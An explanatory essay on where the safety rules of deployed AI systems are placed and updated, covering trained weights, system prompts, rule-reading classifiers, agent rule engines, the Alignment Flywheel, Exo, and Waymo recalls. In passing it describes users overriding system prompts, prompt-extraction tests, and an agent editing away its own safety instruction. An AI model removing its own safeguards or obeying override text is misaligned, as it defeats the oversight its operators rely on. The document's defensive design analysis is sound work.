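# Where to put the safety rules of a deployed AI system so that they can be changed later

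## What safety rules are, and where they can sit

An artificial intelligence (AI) system in use, such as a chatbot or a self-driving car, can do many things that its makers do not want it to do. Its safety rules are whatever determines which actions or outputs it allows, blocks or refers to a person. Some rules are written sentences, while others are contained in the numbers of a trained model, in a map or in a switch. Developers can put them on central servers, on the device, or partly on each. The choice affects how quickly anyone can correct a fault, what the system does when it loses its connection, and who can change its behaviour. Much of the technical literature calls such rules "policies", which is confusing because in machine learning a "policy" is also a learned controller, the thing the rules are supposed to govern.

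Suppose a company runs 10,000 delivery robots on the pavements of several cities. Each robot is an *instance* of the product, and together they are the *fleet*. On each robot, a learned controller, the *acting component*, uses camera images to propose movements. The company also runs a *central service*, servers that assign deliveries, collect reports and send out new software. A city council asks the company to keep its robots off the pavement outside a school between eight and nine in the morning. The company could put that rule in at least six kinds of place.

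### Six forms of safety rule

A safety rule can be **behaviour trained into the weights**, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. A chatbot follows such a rule when it declines to explain how to build a bomb, though nobody has given it an instruction about bombs. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company trained these two models, which anyone can download, to refuse a wide range of requests. The weights contain no line that an engineer can look up and edit, so changing such a rule usually means more training.

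*AI governance challenges part 2*, an article from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes a **system prompt** as text that an application adds to every request, out of the user's sight. A furniture shop might use one to tell its assistant to talk only about furniture and to pass refund disputes to the staff. The shop can edit it in a minute. But the model receives the shop's text and the customer's text as one string, so a customer who tells it to ignore the earlier directions sometimes succeeds. OpenAI trained its downloadable models to rank system messages above developer messages, and developer messages above user messages. This helps, but it also means that a rule in a prompt is only as reliable as the model's trained tendency to obey prompts.

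A **separate classifier** is a second model that labels what goes into or comes out of the first, like the filter that holds back abusive comments on a news site. OpenAI explains in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that developers traditionally label thousands of examples according to a written rule and train the classifier on them. The classifier learns only from the labels, so changing the rule requires retraining. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard model instead takes the written rule as input along with the content to judge, so a developer can change the rule by editing text. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that processing the rule anew each time takes time and computing power. In some of the company's launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of all the computing involved.

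**Explicit written rules** state conditions that an ordinary program checks. For example, a banking app may demand a second confirmation for any transfer above a set sum. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) proposes such rules for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model operates other software. Each rule lists what to match (where a piece of data came from, what kind of action the agent proposes, and on what target), the decision, and a reason for the log. Such a rule could stop an assistant from copying a phone number out of the address book into an email. The same facts always lead to the same decision. But the rules only settle cases that somebody foresaw, so the design sends the rest to a further stage that assesses meaning.

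**Operating limits** restrict where, when or how fast a machine may operate, whatever the acting component's goal. For example, a limit may slow a rental scooter to walking pace in a pedestrian zone. The school rule fits here because it can be written as an area on a map and the times when it applies.

A safety rule can sit in a **hardware interlock**, like the one that stops a microwave oven from heating when the door opens. On a delivery robot, a switch behind the bumper might cut the current to the motors. A well-made interlock doesn't depend on the software, so it keeps working when the software fails, but a software update can't improve it.

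Most products combine several of these. The delivery company would want the bumper switch, the map, and a controller trained to give way to pedestrians, and it could change some of them much faster than others.

### Four questions inside "central or local"

It is tempting to ask simply whether a system's rules are central or local. That runs together four questions with separate answers:

- Who writes the rules?
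- Where does the system reach its verdict on a proposed action?
- Where does it enforce that verdict?
- Who can replace the rules?

The *decision point* is the component that applies the rules and returns a verdict. The *enforcement point* is the component that then lets the action through or stops it. The two can be on the same chip or on different continents.

The council wrote the school rule, though a company employee turns the council's letter into a shape on the map. Each robot's computer checks its planned route against the map and rejects the route if they conflict, and the robot's motor controller enforces that verdict. Only the company can replace the rule, which it does by sending the robots a new map.

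| System | Who writes the rules | Where the verdict falls | Where it takes effect | Who can replace the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone assistant built on the phone maker's own model | Phone maker; app developer adds instructions | Phone | Phone | Phone maker; the developer only for its own instructions |
| Robotaxi | Lawmakers and licensing authority; operator | Car, for driving; operator's servers, for which trips to accept | Brakes and steering; booking service | Operator, within its licence |
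| Hospital chat assistant | Model provider; hospital | Server | Server, before text reaches the screen | Provider for the model; hospital for its own settings |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Developer, through training; whoever runs it may add more | Computer of whoever runs it | Same computer | Whoever holds the copy |

The robotaxi and hospital rows show typical arrangements, and individual products differ. The phone row follows Apple, which lets app developers use the language model built into its phones. According to WWDC Notes' *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models*, a summary of a session at Apple's developer conference, Apple's software automatically checks the text going into and coming out of this model, whatever instructions the developer has added. In the Apple Developer Forums thread *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3*, the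 check had blocked a harmless-looking sentence about the television series *Murderbot*. It ran on the developer's own device, but the developer had no control over it. An Apple employee in the thread advised rewording a blocked prompt or filing a report.

In the last row, the verdict is also reached on a local machine, but there the developer gives up control. OpenAI states that once it releases its downloadable models, it can neither add protections nor revoke access. Asking only whether the rules are "local" would miss this difference between the two systems.

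Even within one product, the verdict on a request may be made in different places. SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?* describes how Siri AI, the assistant in Apple's iOS 27, answers with models on the phone where it can and passes harder requests to Apple's servers. Behaviour trained into the weights then depends on which model handles the request.

One organisation can also write the rules while another controls them. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) provides safety rules for teenage users as ready-made text for the company's rule-reading classifier. OpenAI wrote the rules, but a developer who adopts them runs the classifier and can delete a line. A design like *SAFESHIELD* (2026) would give the hospital its own layer. This design for small language models checks a request on arrival, classifies its intent,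 retrieves evidence for an answer and checks the answer before release. The deploying organisation controls the configuration for these stages, so the hospital could revise the settings without retraining anything.

### Where the distinctions come from

Operating system designers faced the problem of misplaced rules more than fifty years ago. *The Nucleus of a Multiprogramming System* (Brinch Hansen, 1970) describes the software of the RC 4000, a computer from the Danish firm Regnecentralen. Most operating systems at the time assumed a single way of working, such as running jobs in batches or answering users at terminals. Customers who wanted another often found the system hopeless to modify. Replacing it was hardly easier, because all the other software depended on its conventions.

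His answer was a small nucleus with "no built-in strategy". The nucleus could start and stop programs, pass messages between them and keep them from interfering with one another's conversations. Other programs above it set when each program ran and how much memory it got, and an installation could replace them while the machine was running. The nucleus kept a few rules fixed so that the rest could vary. A program could give the programs it had created only resources it already held, and could stop only those programs and their descendants.

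Wulf, Cohen and colleagues (1974) named the principle in *HYDRA*, which describes an operating-system kernel at Carnegie Mellon University. They credited Brinch Hansen with the arguments for a "separation of mechanism and policy" and wrote that much of the difficulty of adapting existing systems came from failing to separate the two. They applied the principle to safety as "protection is a mechanism; security is a policy". Hydra's kernel checked whether a program held an unforgeable token allowing it to use a particular object in a particular way. Others had to decide who should hold which tokens, and if they decided badly, the system would be insecure even if the mechanism worked perfectly. Both papers argue from design experience rather than measurement. Brinch Hansen acknowledged that a final evaluation would have to wait until people had built several operating systems on his nucleus.

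The split between decision point and enforcement point comes from network management. Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin (2000), in *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control*, also known as RFC 2753, dealt with routers that must decide whether to reserve network capacity for a user. The document is informational and sets no standard. In its basic arrangement, an enforcement point on the router sends each request to a decision point on a remote server and does what the answer tells it. The authors also allowed an optional *local decision point* on the router, and with it the procedure has these steps:

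1. The enforcement point picks out the details that the router's configuration assigns to local evaluation. Call this set A. The local decision point returns a partial result, D(A).
2. The enforcement point sends the request, all the details and D(A) to the central decision point.
3. The central decision point reaches its own result, D(Q), combines it with D(A), and returns a final verdict, which the enforcement point must carry out.

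If D(A) is "no", processing can end there, although the router still has to report the refusal. After a local "yes", the enforcement point must still consult the server, even if the request carries none of the details the rules require. Otherwise a user could avoid the rules by leaving those details out.

This asymmetry suits a delivery robot well. If the onboard check rejects a crossing because a cyclist is coming, asking a server gains nothing. If the onboard check approves a route, the central service may still need to reject it because a street closed an hour ago. Yavatkar and colleagues divided rules in much the same way. They wrote that rules of wide scope suit a central server, while fast-changing rules that depend on local conditions may work better on the router. They added that the central decision point may override the local one. The analogy is limited here, because a server should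 not override the robot's refusal to cross in front of the cyclist.

A bigger difficulty is that if every "yes" must come from the server, none can be obtained when the connection fails. The paper required any design to provide for failed servers and broken links, but it did not specify what the enforcement point should do in the meantime. A router can refuse a reservation with little harm, but a robot halfway across a road has no equally harmless way to refuse. Designs for AI agents have since adopted the split between deciding and enforcing. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) manages the rules centrally and enforces them locally, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) has one decision point and four layers of enforcement.

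### How connected the system is

How much any of this matters depends on how often an instance can reach the central service. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, a paper that also reports tests on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, propose five regimes:

| Regime | Connection | Where the model runs | How updates arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
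| C0, cloud-connected | Persistent broadband | Cloud, or cloud and device | Continuously, from the provider |
| C1, edge-assisted | Cloud within reach, but delay or privacy favours local computing | Device, with the cloud as fallback | By frequent synchronisation |
| C2, offline-capable | Works offline and connects periodically | Device | In scheduled windows |
| C3, disconnected with controlled updates | No routine two-way connection | Device | As signed files over controlled channels, including one-way links |
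| C4, air-gapped | No physical connection to outside networks | Device, with everything loaded beforehand | By hand, for example on removable media |

The authors call this their own proposal, not an established standard. It isn't strictly a scale of connectivity, since C0 and C1 may have the same connection and differ only in where the model runs. It is useful because it shows how the problems change between levels. Towards C0 the main security worry is data leaking over the network, while towards C4 it is the updates, the media that carry them and the people who handle them. From C2 onwards, *staleness* also becomes serious. Staleness is how long an instance has been applying old rules since newer ones were issued.

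A hospital assistant on a provider's servers belongs in C0, and Siri AI is close to C1. The delivery robots belong in C2 if the company has built them to keep driving without a signal, even if they are online for most of the day. The categories fit the robots only loosely, because Feretzakis and Papaspyridis had assistants that answer questions in mind and treat delay mainly as a reason to move computing onto the device. A robot has to brake in a fraction of a second, so it cannot wait for a server's response, however good its connection is.

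The school rule doesn't have to act as quickly during a trip, but it does have to reach every robot. If the company sends out the new map at seven in the morning and 3% of the fleet is out of coverage until after nine, 300 robots will still be using the old map, and any of them with a delivery near the school may drive past the gate.

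## Separating the rules from the component that acts

The delivery company can change the school rule overnight because the rule is a shape on a map. If it had instead trained the robots' controller on thousands of recordings of robots keeping away from schools in the morning, the controller might behave just as well on the street. But if the council moved the restricted hour to the afternoon, the company would have to collect new recordings and retrain the controller. It would then have to retest everything the controller does, because the parameters that keep a robot away from the school also help steer it round prams and lamp posts.

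OpenAI's measurements of its own models illustrate these side effects. The company made gpt-oss-safeguard, its rule-reading classifier, by further training its downloadable gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the models before and after this training on tests of ordinary chat. In one test, the system message forbids the words "access granted" unless a secret condition holds, and a user tries to make the model say them. The larger model's score fell from 0.780 to 0.728 and the smaller one's from 0.639 to 0.512. On a test of whether a user can extract the system prompt, the larger model's score rose from 0.832 to 0.993. OpenAI writes that it needs more research to understand why the classifiers tend to do worse on such tests. The lower scores matter little in practice, because the company doesn't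 recommend these models for chatting. But anyone who retrains a model to change one rule has to check for such shifts.

### What separation requires

Moving the rule out of the controller helps only if the two components have a stable interface. The robot's controller might send its route as a list of points with times. As long as that format stays the same, the company can replace either the map or the controller without changing the other.

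The verdict also has to come before the action. Waiting for it adds delay, so providers sometimes let the action go ahead first. OpenAI runs its internal rule-reading model asynchronously in some circumstances so that users don't have to wait, and steps in if the model detects unsafe content. That may be good enough for text on a screen, but it isn't for a bank transfer or a robot turning into traffic.

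Finally, both components need version numbers, and the log needs to record them with each verdict. If a robot drives past the school gate at half past eight, the company has to know whether the robot was using the old map, or the new map with a controller nobody had tested it with.

### The Alignment Flywheel

Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *The Alignment Flywheel*, build a whole architecture on this separation. They call the acting component the *proposer*. It can be a language model, a robot controller or anything else that produces a *trajectory*, their word for a proposed message, tool call or plan. A separate model, the *safety oracle*, scores the trajectory, and an *enforcement layer* lets it through or stops it. Their running example is a hospital assistant that drafts replies to patients. When a patient reports dizziness after starting a new medicine, the steps are these:

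1. The proposer drafts a reassuring reply and suggests no clinical review.
2. The enforcement layer sends the draft and its context to the oracle, which returns a safety score, s, and a *prediction uncertainty*, u.
3. A governance layer around the oracle adds an *audit coverage uncertainty*, u_a. The answer also carries a threshold for each uncertainty and the version number of the oracle and its corrections.
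4. If either uncertainty reaches its threshold, the enforcement layer withholds the draft and puts the case in a queue for review. If both are below their thresholds, it blocks or revises the draft when s counts as unsafe and sends it when s counts as safe.
5. The enforcement layer logs the verdict with the version number.

Because the oracle returns only numbers, the enforcement layer is both the enforcement point and part of the decision point. The layer's settings can vary with risk. For a harmless class of action, an operator may let moderately uncertain cases through and review them afterwards.

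Prediction uncertainty is the oracle's estimate of how reliable its own score is. The oracle might derive it from disagreement among several models. Audit coverage uncertainty comes from outside the oracle, and is high when nobody has checked the oracle's judgments on the kind of case being scored. An oracle trained on data in which dizziness was nearly always harmless could give the reassuring draft a good score with low prediction uncertainty. High audit coverage uncertainty would still hold the draft back until somebody had checked how the oracle handles such complaints.

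The hospital's written norms are used to test the oracle and don't directly enter into the verdict. The design allows for an oracle from an outside vendor who doesn't know the hospital's approval rules or the latest regulations. A red team searches for trajectories that get a safe score but may break a norm. Verifiers check these candidates against the norms, a triage role groups the confirmed breaches, and a refinement role writes corrections. People or programs can fill any of these roles. Cases that the oracle scored as safe with very low uncertainty get priority, because nothing at run time would have held them back. When the hospital changes a norm, the system's behaviour therefore changes only after this process has turned the new norm into corrections.

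The corrections go out in signed batches. Each batch holds one or more corrections, changes to thresholds or audit records, links to the breaches that prompted them, test results, and the version numbers of the parent it modifies and the target it produces. An operator may install a batch only if its signature verifies, the required test evidence is present and the parent version fits the fleet's allowed upgrade path. The design also supports staged rollout and rollback.

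Malomgré and Simoens call the underlying principle *patch locality*, meaning that many safety failures can be fixed by small changes to the oracle and its records, without changing the proposer. This is useful because a proposer may be expensive to train and requalify, while a correction to the oracle is small enough for a person to review. Hand-written rules are often easier to verify, because an engineer can check behaviour directly against the specification, and Malomgré and Simoens don't claim otherwise. But they argue that a new kind of failure may force engineers to rewrite the specification, whereas an oracle that scores actions can take a series of narrow corrections.

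### What the two demonstrations tested

The spatial demonstration has no proposer. It starts with a learned scoring function for points in a cube, which should give a score only to points near an expert's path. The cube is divided into 8,000 cells. Of the cells that scored above a floor of 0.005 at the start, 783 were near the path and 4,927 were too far from it.

Each correction subtracts a bell-shaped amount around a flawed cell. If the learned score at a point p is r, the corrected score is

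max(0, r − S(p)), where S(p) = min(1, Σ exp(−d_k² / 2β_k²)).

Here d_k is the distance from p to the centre of correction k, and β_k is that correction's width. The subtraction is 1 at the centre, enough to bring any score to zero, and fades with distance. A planning program makes corrections wide far from the path and narrow close to it. It shrinks or rejects any correction that would raise a batch's total subtraction at an accepted cell above 0.10. For example, one flawed cell scored 0.68 and was 0.72 from the path, where the distance limit was 0.34. The program set the correction's width to half the excess distance, 0.19, and the cell's score fell to zero.

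After 12 rounds no flawed cells remained, and all 783 accepted cells were still above the floor. On slightly different data, a version that gave every correction the same narrow width had not finished after 25 rounds. These results are good evidence that local corrections can repair a learned function without retraining it. But the 12 rounds produced 739 corrections, almost one for every accepted cell, and the oracle has to account for all of them whenever it scores a point. Each batch was easy to review, but the full set is much harder. An accepted cell also counted as kept if its score dropped but stayed above 0.005, and the check gives no guarantee for unsampled points.

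The patient-portal demonstration runs the complete loop on 15 invented cases, of which six are routine, six are unsafe and three are borderline and already marked for a clinician. Its proposer only passes along prepared drafts. Its oracle is a stand-in formula that weighs medication words, signs of urgency, the quality of the evidence and whether the draft asks for enough human review.

| Portal test | Allowed | Blocked | Escalated to review |
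|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| After one batch | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| After two batches | 9 | 6 | 0 |

A more complex medical variant with 18 cases went from 12 escalations to none, also in two batches.

The corrections are cruder than the table suggests. In one example from the paper, a draft tells a patient he could stop taking warfarin, a blood thinner, and the refinement role adds "stop taking" to a list of forbidden phrases. The oracle then gives any draft containing the phrase a score of zero with an uncertainty of only 0.05. The enforcement layer would therefore also block a draft that told the patient *not* to stop taking warfarin, without sending it to review. The borderline cases moved from escalated to allowed once the system had recorded their class as audited. That entry lowers the audit coverage uncertainty from 0.85 to 0.15, whatever the quality of the audit. Zero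 escalations may therefore mean only that someone has marked the cases as handled, not that the system has learned to handle them.

Malomgré and Simoens present both demonstrations as proof that the architecture runs, and disclaim production safety and clinical validity. Nobody used either system in production. No proposer generated anything, so neither demonstration tested what happens when a capable model produces drafts nobody anticipated. In the sample batch they print, the signature field contains the placeholder "regression-verified" instead of a signature.

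### Rules as table entries and rules as text

More measurements support *OpenAgentFlow*, the rule system for software agents. Its interface is a record with nine fields: the session, the agent, the channel, the type of action, the target, the content, where the content came from, additional context and the time. A tap on a phone screen, a call to a calendar program and a tool call written by a language model all become records of this form, so one rule can cover all three. The system uses the record only to check the action, which continues in its original format if allowed.

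A proposed action passes through up to four stages. Explicit rules come first, followed by a comparison of the content with sensitive values that appeared earlier in the session. A small language model then assesses the meaning of what is still unsettled, and a larger one makes the final decision on the hardest cases and on those that a rule has marked for review. *OpenAgentFlow* reports these results:

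| Test set | Cases | Correct verdicts | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' broad set | 300 | 94.00% | 95.35% | 7.81% |
| Authors' threat set | 200 | 95.50% | 96.08% | 6.38% |
| AgentDojo-Traj, a public benchmark | 1,220 | 97.62% | 96.59% | 1.96% |
| Live runs on an Android emulator | 98 | 90.82% | 82.50% | 3.45% |

The public benchmark is the better test, because the authors wrote the first two sets themselves and their rules covered most of the harms in them. On the benchmark, they also had the larger language model check every action without the earlier stages. That model stopped slightly more of the harmful actions (98.58%) but also 11.41% of the harmless ones. The staged design missed 12 harmful actions instead of 5 but stopped far fewer harmless ones. This tradeoff looks sensible for calendar entries but doubtful for payments. The live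 runs are harder to judge, because the agents sometimes strayed from their scripted tasks. When the authors accounted for what the agents had actually done, accuracy rose to 92.86%.

The tests also covered adding rules after deployment, which matters most here. Six new rules each took effect immediately, with no change to the agent, its prompt or its model. Of the 30 cases involving such changes, 27 came out right. The three errors came from the matching. For instance, a short number could resemble part of a stored phone number closely enough to trigger a rule about phone numbers. So even an explicit rule can affect actions its author did not anticipate.

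The rules for gpt-oss-safeguard are written as ordinary text. OpenAI uses a related internal model, Safety Reasoner, for its own products. The company often launches a product with strict rules and adjusts them as it learns about the risks. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner examines only that.

The models had modest accuracy in an internal OpenAI test that gave them several sets of rules at once and counted an answer as correct only if the text was classified correctly under all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was correct on 46.3% of the texts and the smaller one on 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5-thinking, a much larger general model, and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. Accuracy on a single rule can be much higher than these figures. For example, a model that was right 86% of the time on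 each of five independent rules would get all five right only 47% of the time. On two public sets of messages, the gpt-oss-safeguard models had F1 scores (a measure that combines missed items and false alarms) of about 83% on the first and 79 to 80% on the second, while GPT-5-thinking scored 79.8% and 81.0%.

A rule written as text is easy to inspect and edit, but the model's weights still determine how it is interpreted. OpenAI warns that the model's written reasoning can contain invented content that doesn't reflect the rules it was asked to interpret, so a developer cannot rely on it to learn how the model understood a rule. An engineer can see exactly what an *OpenAgentFlow* rule matches, but such rules miss unforeseen cases. Using both kinds of rule, as *OpenAgentFlow* does with its later stages, looks better than using only one.

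### When the agent may edit its own rules

In the designs described so far, someone other than the acting component changes the rules. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) describes software for running agents that has a similar separation, but lets the agent itself edit one of the two layers. The editable layer, called "policy", contains everything around the language model that shapes its work: prompts, tools, memory and the selection of text that the model sees. The agent can rewrite all of this in the middle of a task. A small protected layer holds the credentials, a history that the agent can add to but not delete from, and a *guardian* that checks each new version of the editable layer that the agent proposes. If the new version passes, it takes effect. Otherwise, the old one stays.

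Self-editing has considerable benefits. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday requests involving several apps, it cut the cost of running the model from $0.359 to $0.141 per task, while the pass rate stayed at 96.9%. In a game based on *RuneScape*, the agent made sixteen edits while training a character's combat skills. It built a fighting tool, which it later revised to give up on targets it repeatedly failed to attack.

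Whether this is safe depends on which layer holds the safety rules. If a developer writes "ask before deleting files" in the prompt, which is in the editable layer, an agent looking for ways to save steps could remove the line. Exo's default guardian would accept the change, because it checks only that the new code builds. Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge that acceptance guarantees only what the guardian checks, and suggest stronger guardians that would try out a revision in a copy of the environment or ask a person to approve it. Their experiments measured cost, speed and task success, but did not test whether safety rules remain in place after editing.

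The systems of the 1970s kept the mechanism fixed and let others replace the policy, but didn't settle who should replace it. In the Alignment Flywheel, the hospital's reviewers or programs working for them can do so, while in Exo the agent that the rules are supposed to govern can. A developer who wants both self-improvement and reliable rules would have to put the rules in the protected layer, next to the credentials.

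### Where an outside check falls short

An outside check can apply a rule only to what the interface carries. The robot's map check receives a route and a time, so it can't apply a rule such as "let wheelchair users pass first", because the wheelchair appears only in the camera images. The company could add the images to the interface, but the check would then need its own vision model, which puts part of the rule back in weights. The company could at least replace those weights without changing the controller. More raw context doesn't always help. *OpenAgentFlow* tested Llama Guard, a general text classifier, on its 300 cases. The classifier was right on 87.33% when it saw only the current action, and on 73.33% when it also received the earlier text of the session. A field that records where a value came from seems to help more than adding more of the transcript.

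Sometimes no field can hold the missing fact, for example when a user has agreed to something out loud. The Flywheel handles this by withholding uncertain cases and referring them to a person. This is reasonable, but it works only if one of the two uncertainties rises. An oracle that never receives the camera images may return a low prediction uncertainty for a route that blocks a wheelchair, so the audits have to catch such cases.

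Harm can also come from a series of steps that are each harmless alone. In *OpenAgentFlow*'s example, an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent uses it in a budget report, and a sales agent sends the report to a customer, which leaks salaries. The remedy is to keep a history of the session at the enforcement point, where it can cover all the agents. *OpenAgentFlow* tested this on 300 cases with AgentSpec, an existing rule checker. When AgentSpec saw only the current action, it stopped nothing and was right on 42.67% of the cases, because that share was harmless. With the same rules and the session history, it was right on 93.00%.

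Session history helps only if the check recognises a value when it reappears. *OpenAgentFlow*'s two rule-based stages missed all ten cases in which the authors had deliberately disguised a sensitive value, and a language model that paraphrases freely could disguise values unintentionally. The history also ends with the session, so detecting a harmful project spread over several weeks or accounts would require a different kind of monitoring.

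The enforcement point cannot check an action that bypasses it. *OpenAgentFlow* states that it covers only the channels its developers have connected to it. The best remedy is to make the enforcement point the only route through which the AI system can act. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Governable AI*, propose this for cars: the AI system can send commands only to a separate rule module, whose hardware connects to the steering and brakes. For software agents, the enforcement point can hold the passwords and keys, so that an action that bypasses it lacks the credentials the bank or mail server requires. Software agents probably get less protection from this approach than robots do, because a robot has only a handful of motors, while an agent with a command line and an internet connection has more ways to act than anyone is likely to list.

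An outside check can't secure a downloaded model, because whoever runs the model can delete the check. Only the rules trained into the weights stay with the model, and further training can remove those too. This is a good reason to keep some rules in the weights even where an outside check exists. OpenAI trains the models in its own products to respond safely and also adds further layers of protection around them.

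The last difficulty is mismatched versions. Suppose the robot's map check tests whether any point of the route lies inside the school area. The old controller put a point on the route every metre, and the check worked. A new controller puts one every fifty metres to save computation, so a route can now cross the school area between two points and still pass the check. Both components meet their specifications, and each would pass its own tests.

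The version numbers in the Flywheel's batches answer part of this. They prevent an operator from applying a correction to an oracle it wasn't written for, and the log records which oracle approved a given action. But a batch lists only the versions of the oracle and its corrections, not of the proposer. Malomgré and Simoens rely on monitoring to detect problems with a new proposer. If the share of blocked actions shifts after it arrives, something may be wrong at the interface. That would reveal the robots' problem only after some of them had driven past the school. A safer practice is to test each new controller with the current rules before release and record the approved pair. Rules written as text need the same care, because replacing the model that reads them effectively changes the rules, even if the wording stays the same. On OpenAI's internal test, the original gpt-oss-120b model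 got 32.5% of the texts entirely right, against 46.3% for the version trained to read rules.

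## What it costs to revise systems already in use

A *revision* is any change to the safety rules or the acting component after a system has gone into use. Suppose the delivery company receives complaints that its robots cut in front of people getting off buses. Its staff have to notice that the complaints share a cause and find it, which may take an afternoon if the logs record every verdict with its version numbers, and weeks if they don't. Then they have to build the change, perhaps by drawing a slow zone around each bus stop on the map or by retraining the controller. The change then needs *requalification*, the testing or approval required before the company may use it. For a slow zone, this is little more than a check that the robots obey it and still finish their rounds. A retrained controller needs new tests of everything it does, and perhaps a regulator's approval, although some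 laws allow regulators to approve planned changes in advance.

The company pays once to diagnose the problem, build the revision and requalify the system, whether it has ten robots or 10,000. Its other costs grow with the fleet. Every robot has to receive the revision, and may have to stop work while the company looks for a fix or the new software installs. Some robots never receive it because they are in a cellar without a signal, have no free storage, or belong to a customer who has switched off updates.

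Moving the rules to a server makes delivery faster and leaves fewer robots unreached. It does much less for diagnosis or testing.

### How much harm the delay allows

The cost of slow delivery can be put into a formula. Let N be the number of instances and h the rate of harmful events per unrevised instance per day. Let u(t) be the share of the fleet still unrevised t days after release, which is one minus the *reach* of the revision. The expected number of harmful events over a period of T days is then

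E = N × h × ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt.

The integral is the number of days the whole fleet would have to stay unrevised to cause the same harm. With 10,000 robots and h = 1 in 10,000, the unrevised fleet causes one harmful event a day on average, so the integral also equals the expected number of events.

| Revision | Value of the integral, in days | Expected harmful events |
|---|---|---|
| Server change, live for all robots after one hour | 1/24 | 0.04 |
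| Device update, with half the remaining robots updating every 7 days | 7 / ln 2 = 10.1 | 10 |
| The same update, but 5% of robots never install it (first year) | 0.95 × 10.1 + 0.05 × 365 = 27.8 | 28 |

The second row is based on exponential uptake, u(t) = 2^(−t/7). The median robot updates after seven days, but the average wait is ten because a few robots take many weeks. In the last row, 18 of the 28 events come from the 500 robots that never update, and those robots will cause another 18 the following year. Halving the median wait to three and a half days would prevent about five events in the first year, while getting half of the 500 robots to update like the rest would prevent about nine. A company with a limited budget should probably spend it on the robots that never update.

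The formula counts harmful events only from release, which overstates the server's relative advantage. If diagnosis, building and testing take 28 days and the faulty robots keep working, they cause 28 harmful events before a fix is ready. The total is then about 28 with a server change and 38 with a device update that every robot eventually installs, so the server prevents ten events, or about a quarter of the total. This is another reason to keep rules separate from the controller, because a rule that an engineer can edit shortens the 28 days before release as well as the ten after it.

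The formula also assumes that the revision works. If it prevents only 80% of the harm, the fleet will still cause 73 events a year even after every robot has installed it. A complete fix that misses 5% of the robots would leave 28. Effectiveness is harder to measure than reach, so a company can easily report full reach and think that it has finished.

Finally, the formula uses the same h for every instance, which is rarely true. A robot that hasn't updated because it is stored in a warehouse harms nobody, while one that hasn't updated because it works day and night, with no idle hour for the installation, may be the most dangerous in the fleet. A more careful calculation would weight each unrevised instance by its own rate.

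The company could also ground the robots until the fix arrives. Each robot-day off the street prevents 1/10,000 of a harmful event on average, so grounding is worthwhile if one event is worse than losing 10,000 robot-days of deliveries. If a robot earns $40 a day, that threshold is $400,000, which would justify grounding the robots to prevent a death but not a bruised ankle. A narrower restriction can have a much lower threshold. If keeping the robots away from bus stops eliminates 5% of deliveries and prevents 90% of the harm, the threshold is about $22,000.

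### Waymo's recalls

In two recalls in 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, first restricted its cars and later repaired the driving software. In a recall of this kind, the manufacturer reports the defect and its remedy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, and can send the remedy as an over-the-air update, without bringing the cars to a garage.

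On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected water on a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and drove on. The flood swept it into a creek in San Antonio, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). That same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop all 3,791 affected vehicles from driving at times and in places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, according to its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo could act so quickly because it changed where and when the cars drove and left the driving software alone, though that software could still slow for a flooded lane without stopping.

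Flooding in Atlanta a month later showed the restriction's weakness. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes a trip by one of the newspaper's videographers, whose car got stuck three times. The car entered one flooded road at normal speed, and twice a customer service agent had to reverse it out of the water. Waymo said the flooding had begun before the National Weather Service issued its flash flood advisory. Advisories were only one of the company's inputs, but a restriction based on weather information can't help much when a road floods before the information arrives. Waymo did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to a burst water main.

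By the end of November 2026, there was no public sign that Waymo had shipped the final remedy for flooded roads. Its filing described the remedy as still in development, and NHTSA replied by requiring an amended report with a description. On 18 November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and held up traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). This shows that the problem remained, though it doesn't prove that the software was unchanged, since an improved car can also get stuck.

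Waymo shipped a software remedy for freeway work zones. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned work zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had operational measures that improved the cars' response to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo amended on 2 July, gives two causes: the software sometimes failed to recognise the work zone, and it sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. Changing the map can keep cars off a road, but it can't correct how the software weighs hazards.

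According to that filing, Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May, one day after the Bay Area events. It began installing new software 28 days later, on 16 June, and by 29 June every vehicle capable of driverless operation had it. Diagnosis, building and testing therefore took about twice as long as delivery. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, after 37 days. The new software recognised work zones better, ranked them above other freeway hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a work zone.

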